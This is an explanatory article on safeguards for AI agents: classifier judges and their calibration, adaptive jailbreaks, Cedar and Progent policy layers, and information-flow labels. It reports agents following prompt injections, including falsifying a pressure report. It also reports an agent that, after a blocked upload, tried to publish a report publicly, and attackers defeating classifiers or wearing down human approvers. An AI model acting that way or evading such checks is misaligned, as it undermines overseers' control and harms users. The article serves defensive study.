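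Developers can also improve a classifier without changing the model it guards. Pal and colleagues first run theirs in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic without blocking anything, and widen its description to cover legitimate requests it had overlooked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo supplied successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the judge, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

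Developers can update a classifier quickly. After Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 and the model went offline, Anthropic brought it back with a new classifier. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses*, the classifier blocks that exploit more than 99% of the time. However, the figure covers only one known attack, which researchers had to find before Anthropic could block it.

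The third advantage is measurement. Researchers can also measure how often a model obeys its system prompt, as McCauley and colleagues did, but a prompt has no threshold to adjust. With a classifier, the developer can see how many more false blocks a lower miss rate would bring and set the threshold accordingly. Measurement also lets developers compare a classifier fairly with the alternative, which for many agents is a person clicking "approve". Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but users of the real product approve 97% of permission requests, so inattention is probably common there too.

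### Why no wrapper beats the curve

The ROC curve plots a classifier's false-block rate against its miss rate at every threshold. Ray shows when adding something around the classifier, such as a vote among several thresholds or a rule that reconsiders borderline scores, cannot give a developer a better tradeoff than the curve already offers.

Let $I$ be the information available before the decision, and let $\text{roc}_I(\beta)$ be the lowest false-block rate that any rule using $I$ can reach while missing at most a share $\beta$ of violations. An old result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the best rule. For each possible value of $I$, compute the ratio

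$$\Lambda(I)=\frac{P(I\mid\text{forbidden})}{P(I\mid\text{permitted})}$$

and block the values with the highest ratios first, since they stop the most violations per false block. The rule continues until it misses no more than $\beta$, and may have to decide at random for cases exactly on the boundary. A wrapper that uses the same $I$ is just another rule based on $I$, and the best rule was already at least as good as all of those.

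The limit set by the theorem depends on what $I$ is. If $I$ is a single score from one classifier, no processing of that score can beat its curve. If $I$ is the whole conversation, a badly trained classifier may be far from the best curve, and retraining can bring it closer. Extra information can also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers, so the second score adds information to the first. The improvement in Apollo's tests also came mainly from giving the judge more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private.

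A separate experiment by Ray shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on its ability to use context. Each of 123 pairs contained the same action twice, once instructed by the user and once by text in a tool's output. A judge that ignored the source would rank the unauthorised action, the one prompted by the tool's output, as riskier half the time, as a model with 0.5 billion parameters did. A 3-billion-parameter model ranked it as riskier in 56% of pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 97%.

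Ray also compared 23 judges on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attacker goals. Ray measured each judge by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen permitted item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not reliably do better. No judge was demonstrably better than the reference judge, Gemma-2-9B, which had an AUC of 0.813, and only one was worse by one of two statistical tests.

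With 132 items, the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, so this result doesn't show that the judges are equally good. The test also used instructions without the surrounding conversation. Some apparent errors may come from the labelling, since a panel of models agreed with one another more than with the labels. A developer choosing a judge should not rely on AUC alone, because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. Ray suggests stating a target, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks.

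### What calibration certifies

Calibration chooses the threshold from data. Conformal calibration, the version Ray studies, comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of scores. Suppose a task has $H$ steps and the developer wants the chance of letting through any violation during the task to be at most $\delta$. The developer collects $n$ examples of violations, scores them, and computes

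$$k=\left\lfloor (n+1)\,\frac{\delta}{H}\right\rfloor$$

The threshold is the $k$-th lowest of the $n$ scores. If a new violation is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most $k/(n+1) \le \delta/H$. The chance that this happens at least once in $H$ steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most $\delta$.

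When $k$ is zero, no score qualifies and the procedure blocks everything. This satisfies the guarantee, which limits misses but not false blocks. All 23 judges blocked everything when Ray asked for at most 5% misses on a single decision. Calibration used half the AgentDojo violations, so $n$ was only 17 or 18. Since 5% of $n+1$ was less than one, $k$ was zero. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

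More examples help, but long tasks need many of them. For a 20-step task with a 5% target, the procedure blocks everything unless it has at least 399 examples. A developer can avoid dividing by $H$ by calibrating on whole tasks, but those tasks have to resemble the ones the agent will handle later.

That resemblance is the weak point of the guarantee. The old and new violations must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Examples of romantic role-play written by adults for a training set may not be exchangeable with what 15-year-olds write. An attacker breaks this condition deliberately. Ray added a short, fixed piece of text to what the judges read, without changing the underlying request. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested this way. Results were inconclusive for the other three, including two Claude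 models whose miss rates appeared to fall.

### When a block changes what the agent tries next

Developers often estimate a classifier's error rates by running it on recordings of an agent whose actions were not being blocked. Once the classifier starts to block, the agent may do something that is not in the recordings. For example, in one of the three incidents in Anthropic's account of its own use, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The judge stopped the attempt.

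Ray proves that this can defeat any analysis of the recordings. Two assistants may behave identically until something blocks them. After a block, the first moves on to something harmless, while the second may propose another violation. Preventing all harm therefore requires more blocks for the second assistant, including blocks on permitted actions if the judge cannot tell them from violations. But the recordings of both assistants are the same, so no calculation from them can reveal the difference.

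Ray ran a small agent through 949 simulated tasks containing prompt injections, first without a judge and then with each of two judges that could block its calls.

| | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent did. In the group of office tasks where no attack had succeeded, it cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. In a second run of 389 matched tasks, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it in place. The larger judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Ray attributes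 these new successes to blocks that led the agent to take different actions, though some may be ordinary variation between runs.

Anthropic plans for this in its coding agent. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person. This also makes false blocks less disruptive, because after most of them the agent can retry instead of abandoning the task. For a household assistant, that person would have to be the parent, since a child should not decide whether to lift the block.

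### Attackers who adapt

Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make a classifier look more effective than it is. At Anthropic's request, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with the judge on, and Anthropic reports that none succeeded. But without the judge or any other added safeguard, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of how well the judge works. The attacks had also been prepared against an older model and did not adapt to the models being tested.

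Attackers who do adapt have had much more success. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that works across all the target questions, for their final system. In February, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. By May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) had reported that the strongest attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifier on three Claude models.

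Defenders reply, with good evidence, that a classifier can be worth having even if a determined expert can beat it, because each layer makes an attack take more effort. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system eventually broke. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal attack on Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, and 100 hours to find the only one they found against the exchange classifier.

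Classifiers also used to limit what attackers gained, because the workarounds needed to get past them made the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. The strongest attack in the May study reduced capability by less than 5%, so this protection has largely gone. Automation also weakens the argument that classifiers help by making attacks take longer, since an hour of a program's work costs an attacker less than an hour of an expert's.

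Few 15-year-olds will spend 100 hours trying to get a romantic story out of a household assistant, so a much weaker safeguard might deter most of them. But companies have built their strongest classifiers for weapons, and that protection does not automatically extend to other subjects. In Davies's tests, breaking the safeguards on biological misuse took about five hours, compared with about ten minutes for other harmful content.

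## The case for a policy layer that checks each tool call

A determined user can search for wording that gets past a classifier, and text planted on a web page can give the model instructions that conflict with its system prompt. Neither attack works directly on a policy layer, because the conversation is not part of its input.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a policy layer that checks each tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, put the policy layer between the model and its tools, and let the agent plan freely within the policy's limits.

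Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the guarantee an exact form. Let $P$ be a policy and $c$ a tool call. The layer returns $P(c)=c$ if the policy allows the call, and something else, such as an error message, if it doesn't. The permitted calls are then

$$A(P)=\{c \mid P(c)=c\}$$

The layer runs only calls in the set $A(P)$, whose definition does not refer to the model. A cleverer attack can change which calls the model proposes, but it can't add calls to the set. The probability of running a call outside $A(P)$ is zero at every step, so the risk does not grow with the length of the task, as it does with instructions. This assumes that the rules and facts are right and that no call bypasses the layer.

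Supporters also compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to a database. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could treat the text only as data. They did not solve it by getting better at recognising malicious text. Nobody can do the same inside a model's input, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. A tool call does have that kind of structure, so a program can check it.

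### One check, step by step

Suppose the nine-year-old has asked for something scary and the model proposes playing a film rated 15.

1. The harness holds the call and passes it to the layer with the identity of the signed-in user. The player has received nothing yet.
2. The layer puts the arguments in a standard form, here by turning the film's title into a catalogue number.
3. It fetches the attributes that the rules need: the user's age from the household account and the film's minimum age from the catalogue.
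4. It evaluates the rules.
5. It runs the call, refuses it, substitutes another action or asks a person.
6. It records the call, the decision and the rule responsible.

An otherwise sound rule can fail if it handles arguments carelessly, because the same file or address can often be written in several ways. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compiles 33 variants of harmful calls and counts how many each of four monitors would admit. A list of permitted tools admitted 27. Simple checks on the arguments admitted 18, and a hardened version admitted 6. The strictest monitor, which permits only the calls that the current task requires, admitted one.

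The source of each fact matters just as much. One of AWS's examples allows a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, while the quantity comes from the model's own call. Trusting that quantity is reasonable because the tool will use the same number. But the player ignores a film's rating, so if the rule took the rating from the call, the model could supply a false one and still play the horror film.

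A refused tool call need not end the task. By default, Progent returns a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to try another way to meet the user's request. Its rules can also stop the agent or leave the decision to the user. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language that can also substitute a different action. For example, when another vehicle is within 10 metres of a self-driving car, a rule can increase the following distance. The household assistant could replace the refused film with a search for ghost stories suitable for a nine-year-old.

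A policy layer can require a person's approval before a tool call runs, much as parental controls do for restricted videos on television. Amazon's developer documentation describes a PIN prompt that appears when a viewer reaches a restricted video, which stays locked until someone enters the right PIN. This ensures parental approval only as long as the child doesn't know the PIN.

A record of each decision lets someone find out later why a film did or didn't play. AWS's service writes every decision to an audit log, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

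### Rule A written as a policy

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that each rule either permits or forbids, names who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action) and what they want to do it to (the resource), and may add conditions. Rule A, which says that nobody may play a title rated above their age, takes a few lines:

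```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"play",
  resource
)
when { resource.minimumAge <= principal.age };
```

Cedar denies calls by default, and one matching `forbid` rule overrides all matching `permit` rules. The condition for the film rated 15 is false for the nine-year-old, so no rule permits the call and the layer refuses it. It is true for the 15-year-old, so the film plays.

Now suppose a visiting cousin uses the assistant, and the account has no age for them. The rule fails with an error because it reads an attribute that doesn't exist. Cedar's *Policy examples* says that Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. No other policy permits the call, so the layer refuses it. Cedar also lists the failed rule in its diagnostics, so a developer can see that the refusal came from a missing age and not from the film's rating.

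A developer who thinks of Rule A as a prohibition might write it the other way round, permitting everyone to play films and forbidding the unsuitable ones:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"play", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"play", resource)
when { resource.minimumAge > principal.age };
```

The two versions agree whenever the age is known, so a test with the household's three members would find no difference between them. They disagree about the cousin:

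| User | Rule A as a permission | Rule A as a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 9 | Condition false, refused | Prohibition applies, refused |
| Aged 15 | Condition true, plays | Prohibition doesn't apply, plays |
| Age unknown | Error, permission ignored, refused | Error, prohibition ignored, plays |

Cedar's security guidance warns developers that an error in a policy removes that policy from the decision. LEANGUARD's formula avoids this problem by refusing the call whenever any part of the evaluation fails. In Cedar, developers can avoid it by writing the rule as a permission, or by making the prohibition apply unless an age exists and is high enough. Cedar can also check rules against a description of the data before anyone uses them, which catches misspelt names and comparisons between text and numbers.

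These checks cannot detect when a rule differs from what its author meant. AWS's introductory example is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Writing `<` instead of `<=` in Rule A would likewise stop the 15-year-old from watching films rated 15.

### What a rule can mention

Cedar evaluates one request at a time. Its rules can refer to the user, the action, the resource and any context the application supplies, so they can take the agent's earlier actions into account only if the application includes them in that context. Cedar leaves out loops and stored state so that evaluation always finishes and other programs can prove properties of the rules. Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, is less restrictive. Its rules can search any structured data the application provides, such as a child's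 full list of purchases this month, and can fetch data from the web while they run. A rule that fetches web data may give different answers to the same request.

AgentSpec rules have a trigger, a check and an outcome. The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's environment or the end of a task. The check is a function, usually written in Python, that can examine the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. This would allow a rule such as "no purchases in a session where the agent has read a web page". Developers can also choose an outcome that prompts the model to reconsider its plan, which leaves the decision to the model.

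In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a simulated household robot hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. One rule allowed the robot to pour only onto objects on a list of suitable ones. With rules in place, the robot completed none of the tasks in any of the ten hazard categories, compared with up to 79% of the tasks in a category without them. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules from a tenth of the cases, those rules caught 71% of the hazards in the rest.

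*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more conventional attribute-based system. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity and trust level, the tool's properties, the call's arguments, the destination address and the session history. A rule can allow a call, deny it or send it for review, and people who don't write code can create rules by filling in a form. Some of the checks use a language model, so installing AgentGuard does not guarantee that every decision is deterministic. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many attacks it stops.

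Progent's rules cover only tool names and arguments, but its policy can change during a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in an email from Alice. At first, the policy lets the agent only search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model then proposes a new policy that lets the agent read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name.

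This creates an opening for attackers, because the model that proposes these changes reads text from outside. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted instructions may lead it to loosen the limits. Progent's answer is to compare the old policy $P$ with the proposed one $P'$ using a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly. If

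$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

the change only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, then, the permitted set can only shrink, even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the policy. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the public test of prompt injection, 6% of changes needed approval.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns its rules from recordings of an agent at work. It groups similar inputs, turns each group into a text pattern with numerical limits, and records which tool calls followed which. One learned policy lets a research agent read certain files between 07:33 and 20:25, the hours covered by the recordings. Using rules learned from 60 recorded runs of each of two applications, the system caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate requests.

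Learned rules need careful review. Abaev and colleagues explain that the research agent's policy limits it to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern also accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces, so the folder limits have no effect. Even a correct learned rule only describes past behaviour. In the household, it would permit an unsuitable film if the child had watched several during the recording period, and might refuse the first cartoon on a holiday morning.

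### Services available in 2026

AWS's version, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, became generally available on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and evaluates it before allowing access. Customers write rules in Cedar, or in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. If the rules would always refuse a tool, the gateway leaves it out of the agent's tool list, and still refuses the call if the model guesses the tool's name.

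Rule A would take some extra work there, because conditions in AgentCore can refer to the call's arguments and the user's token, and a film's rating shouldn't come from either. A developer could instead make the comparison in custom code, which AWS lets customers run before each tool call.

Red Hat, which sells software for running applications on company servers, addresses the same problem more broadly. In *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, Ableidinger (2026) warns that an agent on a laptop typically inherits all of its user's access, including to the network and any credentials in memory. She recommends combining containment, identity and governance, with rules on tool calls as only one part. Microsoft publishes an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, though Luo and colleagues note that the checks it makes after a tool runs are fixed in its code.

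### A test with the model as the untrusted part

Aljumaily and colleagues published the fullest comparison of these methods with prompts and detectors in November 2026. They built 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools, some of which sent email, edited configurations or changed settings on industrial equipment. Each attack was a prompt injection. A separate program determined whether the attack had succeeded by checking what the agent had changed, without using output from any of the defences.

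The study tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 156 attacks per defence. The strictest defence, the task-bound monitor, permits only the tool calls that the user's request authorises, and it limits where confidential data may go.

| Defence | 1.5B: attack proposed | 1.5B: carried out | 7B: attack proposed | 7B: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
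| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning, marked text and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the models still proposed most of what the attackers wanted, but only 2 of 156 attacks succeeded with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger. All of these were on one task, in which the user had asked for a written report on a pressure reading and the planted text told the agent to falsify it. The user had authorised writing the report, and a false report uses the same tool and file as a true one. Each of the 13 tasks had 12 attacks, so the larger model falsified the report in all 12 attacks on that task.

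In the table, the detector stopped all 156 attacks with the larger model and the monitor did not stop them all, so monitors don't always stop more attacks. The monitor's advantage is that one can work out in advance what will get past it. The detector's result depended on the model and on a fixed set of attacks, and nobody tried to fool it.

Aljumaily and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitor's permissions match the list their scoring program uses to define an authorised action. The monitor's near-perfect score on the other 12 tasks is partly a result of this match. A real developer has to write the permissions without a ready-made list of correct ones. When the researchers left out rules at random in simulations, harm rose roughly in proportion to the number missing.

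### How Progent did against an attacker who adapts

Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it, while on the ASB benchmark Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They automatically approved every proposed policy change to imitate a careless user. The results are more impressive because they didn't rely on careful review, but they don't measure the guarantee about shrinking permissions, which depends on somebody refusing bad changes. When a person reviewed the changes on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

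The attacks in these benchmarks do not adapt to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues recall that researchers broke twelve published defences. Most of these had reported almost no successful attacks, but the researchers' attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They tested Progent similarly, with an attack aimed at the model that writes its policies. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent.

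This test was very narrow, using one weak agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks in each of three settings. In one of those settings, no attack worked even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single adapted attack by hand. They suspect that disguising the instruction as harmless made the agent less likely to follow it. If so, the low figure is due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence. They did not test an attack that uses only permitted tools, which one would expect Progent to fail to stop. Shi and colleagues had tried three adapted attacks, one automated, and found only slight increases.

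### Harm within the rules

The falsified report is an example of a general weakness. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as steering a shopping agent towards one of several acceptable products, or attacks that act only through the agent's text. Rule A does not cover text either, so the layer will block the horror film but will not stop the model from telling the nine-year-old the plot.

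Defenders of policy layers reply that these layers at least cap the damage. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a completely compromised model that tried every attack they had. Without a monitor, a severe attack succeeded in every episode. With the task-bound monitor, some attack succeeded in 23% of episodes, but none was severe, and average harm fell from 10 to 0.69 on a ten-point scale. These figures depend on how they scored harm. They gave every file write a 3, whatever the file contained, but writing a false pressure reading at a real plant could be far worse.

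A developer can also add a control that examines content. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that AWS connected its content classifiers to the same policy service in June. Using the classifiers reintroduces their errors, but only in the content checks, and a call that a fixed rule refuses stays refused even if a classifier allows it.

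### Rules that fit badly

Written rules are often cruder than the judgement they replace. In Wang and colleagues' tests of a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 programs as risky, but the researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of them harmless. Rules can also be too loose. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* counts hand-written policies as a main weakness of Progent, because its guarantee is only as good as the policy, and people tend to get policies wrong.

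The usual reply is that mistakes in policy rules are easier to find and correct than a model's mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder's case for default-deny implies that this is truer of rules that are too strict than of rules that are too loose, because people complain when a rule is too strict.

Strict rules can also stop an agent from finishing its work, but the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues' robot completed 54.3% of its safe tasks with the rules in place, compared with 58.6% without them. Shi and colleagues found little or no loss with Progent, whereas Narisetty and colleagues found that completed tasks fell from 45% to 27% and that each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The latter figures come from tasks under attack. A likely reason for the gap is that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote Narisetty and colleagues' policies, while Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o. Aljumaily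 and colleagues tested the task-bound monitor, where no model writes the rules. Their larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without the monitor. Their smaller model improved from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked unauthorised calls that the model was making by mistake.

The check itself seems to add little overhead, but a poorly written policy can cause serious problems. Writing good policies for every task takes the most work. Having a model write them saves labour but brings back some of the unpredictability that the layer was meant to remove.

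### Approvals that nobody reads

Some tasks seem to require sending hard cases to a person. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The untrusted text has to determine the action, so a rule against acting on such text would make the task impossible.

But people stop paying attention, as with the coding agent whose users approved 97% of its requests. AWS warns of the same fatigue and advises against making approval the main control. Aljumaily and colleagues built it into their simulation. Leaving out a term for general workload, their reviewer catches a bad request with probability

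$$h=0.9\times 0.93^{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of requests the attacker has already caused. The reviewer catches 90% at first and about 44% after ten. With a reviewer and no monitor, a compromised model always got a severe action approved in the end. Even with a reviewer who never tired, it succeeded in 93% of episodes, simply by asking many times. These are assumptions about people, not measurements of them.

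A policy layer can address this by asking for approval rarely and using another fixed rule to limit the number of requests. When the simulation automatically refused every request after the first in an episode, severe actions fell from 100% to 17% without a monitor, and there were none with the task-bound monitor. The limit reduced task completion by at most about four percentage points. A household could likewise allow one PIN request for a film each evening and refuse the rest, so that a nine-year-old can't wear a parent down by asking repeatedly.

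## Policies that follow data from one action to the next

Rule B forbids sending anything from a child's school records outside the household. The assistant may read the records because it helps with homework, and it may send messages as part of its job. The parent objects only when a message to an outsider contains information from the records.

A policy layer that checks one call at a time cannot enforce Rule B. Suppose the assistant proposes sending a file called `holiday.txt` to the children's grandmother, who lives in another town. On Monday the file contains a packing list. On Tuesday the assistant copies a school report over it and proposes the same call. Rule B allows the call on Monday and forbids it on Tuesday, but a fixed set of permitted calls either includes the call or doesn't, so the layer gives the same answer on both days.

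Inspecting the file would catch an obvious school report. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that a content filter can detect a social security number in an email without detecting that the agent had read a confidential database before writing it. A sentence like "she's behind in reading" could come from the school report or from an aunt's email, and Rule B covers it only if it came from the report.

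### Rules over an agent's whole history

Kaptein and colleagues, whose subtitle is "Policies on Paths", propose making every policy a function of everything the agent has done so far:

$$\pi_j(A,P_i,s^*,\Sigma)\longrightarrow[0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is its path up to step $i$, $s^*$ is the step it proposes, and $\Sigma$ contains facts shared by all of an organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step violates policy $j$. A list of permitted tools is a special case that cannot detect violations that depend on earlier steps.

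The shared facts matter when agents work together. In one example, a bank keeps its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a check that covers both agents can find the breach.

In practice, the check rarely needs the agent's full path. It can keep a short summary that it updates after each step, such as whether a person has given approval and the highest sensitivity of anything the agent has read. The paper's example of a rule against leaks gives any external message a violation score equal to that highest sensitivity divided by the maximum possible.

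The proposal is conceptual and comes without experiments, and two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, a company that builds such an engine. They acknowledge that the engine's scores are not yet real probabilities, because nobody has enough labelled records of agents at work to calibrate them. The way they combine policies also needs care. The chance that a step violates at least one policy is

$$v_i=1-\prod_j(1-\pi_j)$$

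so twenty policies that each assign a harmless step a 5% chance of violation add up to 64%, and the engine might block it.

Recording only the highest sensitivity level the assistant has read so far is too crude for Rule B, because after reading a school report the assistant could not send the grandmother even a packing list. A more precise check has to record information about each piece of data.

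### Labels and their joins

An information-flow label records the sensitivity or origin of data, and the system copies the label to anything derived from that data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, connects recent systems that use these labels to work by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning in 1976.

Labels are ordered by how much they restrict data. With two levels, $\text{Public}\sqsubseteq\text{Sensitive}$ means that Sensitive data is at least as restricted as Public data. The join of two labels, written $\sqcup$, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, so $\text{Public}\sqcup\text{Sensitive}=\text{Sensitive}$. A summary of a public page and a sensitive one is therefore labeled Sensitive.

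A label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join is then the set of people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent answering Alex's emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

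so it may not reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the reply could go out automatically. In the household, if each child may read only their own school report and the parent may read both, a comparison of the two reports is for the parent alone.

Labels for origin work the same way, with $\text{Trusted}\sqsubseteq\text{Untrusted}$. Anything derived from an untrusted web page is untrusted, even if most of it came from elsewhere. A rule that only trusted data may influence a purchase would stop an instruction planted in the page from causing one.

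Let $\sigma(f)$ be the label of file $f$, and let $T$ be the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read during the session. A simplified version of the rules in *Tether* updates them as follows:

| Action | Effect on labels |
|---|---|
| Read $f$ | $T$ becomes $T\sqcup\sigma(f)$ |
| Write to $f$ | $\sigma(f)$ becomes $\sigma(f)\sqcup T$ |
| Copy $f$ to $g$ | $\sigma(g)$ becomes $\sigma(f)$ |
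| Send $f$ | No change |

Before a file $f$ goes to an outsider, the policy requires $T\sqcup\sigma(f)\sqsubseteq\text{Public}$. Copying a file does not change $T$, because a program can copy the file without the model seeing its contents.

### Rule B, worked through

The school report starts as Sensitive, and `holiday.txt` and the assistant's context start as Public.

| Proposed action | Decision | Context afterwards | `holiday.txt` afterwards |
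|---|---|---|---|
| Send `holiday.txt` to the grandmother | Allowed | Public | Public |
| Copy the school report to `holiday.txt` | Allowed | Public | Sensitive |
| Send `holiday.txt` to the grandmother | Refused | Public | Sensitive |
| Read the school report | Allowed | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Write to the grandmother, "We arrive at six" | Refused | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Send the parent a summary of the report | Allowed | Sensitive | Sensitive |

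The first and third calls are identical, so only the label on the file distinguishes them. Renaming the report makes no difference, and neither would copying it ten more times. Rule B does not restrict the last message because the parent lives in the household.

The fifth row is a false block. The message contains nothing from the report, but the layer blocks it because the model wrote it after reading the report, and the layer cannot reliably determine which parts of the input the model used.

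A policy could instead search a log of past events for a copy followed by a send. *Tether* compares labels with this approach, using Dogwood, an extension of the Cedar policy language that AWS introduced in 2026. Dogwood's rules can refer to earlier events, by default within the last 24 hours, but they have no recursion, so the author has to write a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. With $m$ kinds of copying action and chains of up to $k$ copies, that takes

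$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}m^j$$

patterns, or 120 for three kinds and four copies. A fifth copy gets through. A single rule against sending anything written after the agent touched the report would catch every chain, but it would also stop unrelated files.

This objection applies to one language, not to rules over histories in general. A label summarizes the history, and it fits easily into Kaptein and colleagues' framework.

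### CaMeL and the fixed plan

In 2025, CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", used labels to defend against prompt injection. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, CaMeL builds on a pattern the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans and has access to tools, while a second, quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text so that the first never sees it.

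Suppose the parent asks the assistant to find the dentist's latest email and send the appointment time to the school.

1. The planning model reads only the parent's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the time, send the time to the school.
2. A restricted interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the time, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable, with a tag recording where it came from.
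4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against the policy.

A line planted in the email can still change a value the program uses, though it cannot add a step, because the program already exists and the planning model never reads the email. If the parent had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gave, an attacker could supply the address. Willison's pattern alone does not prevent this, so CaMeL adds the tags and checks them at each call.

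*ConfGuard* reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo. This figure measures useful work completed, not attacks stopped.

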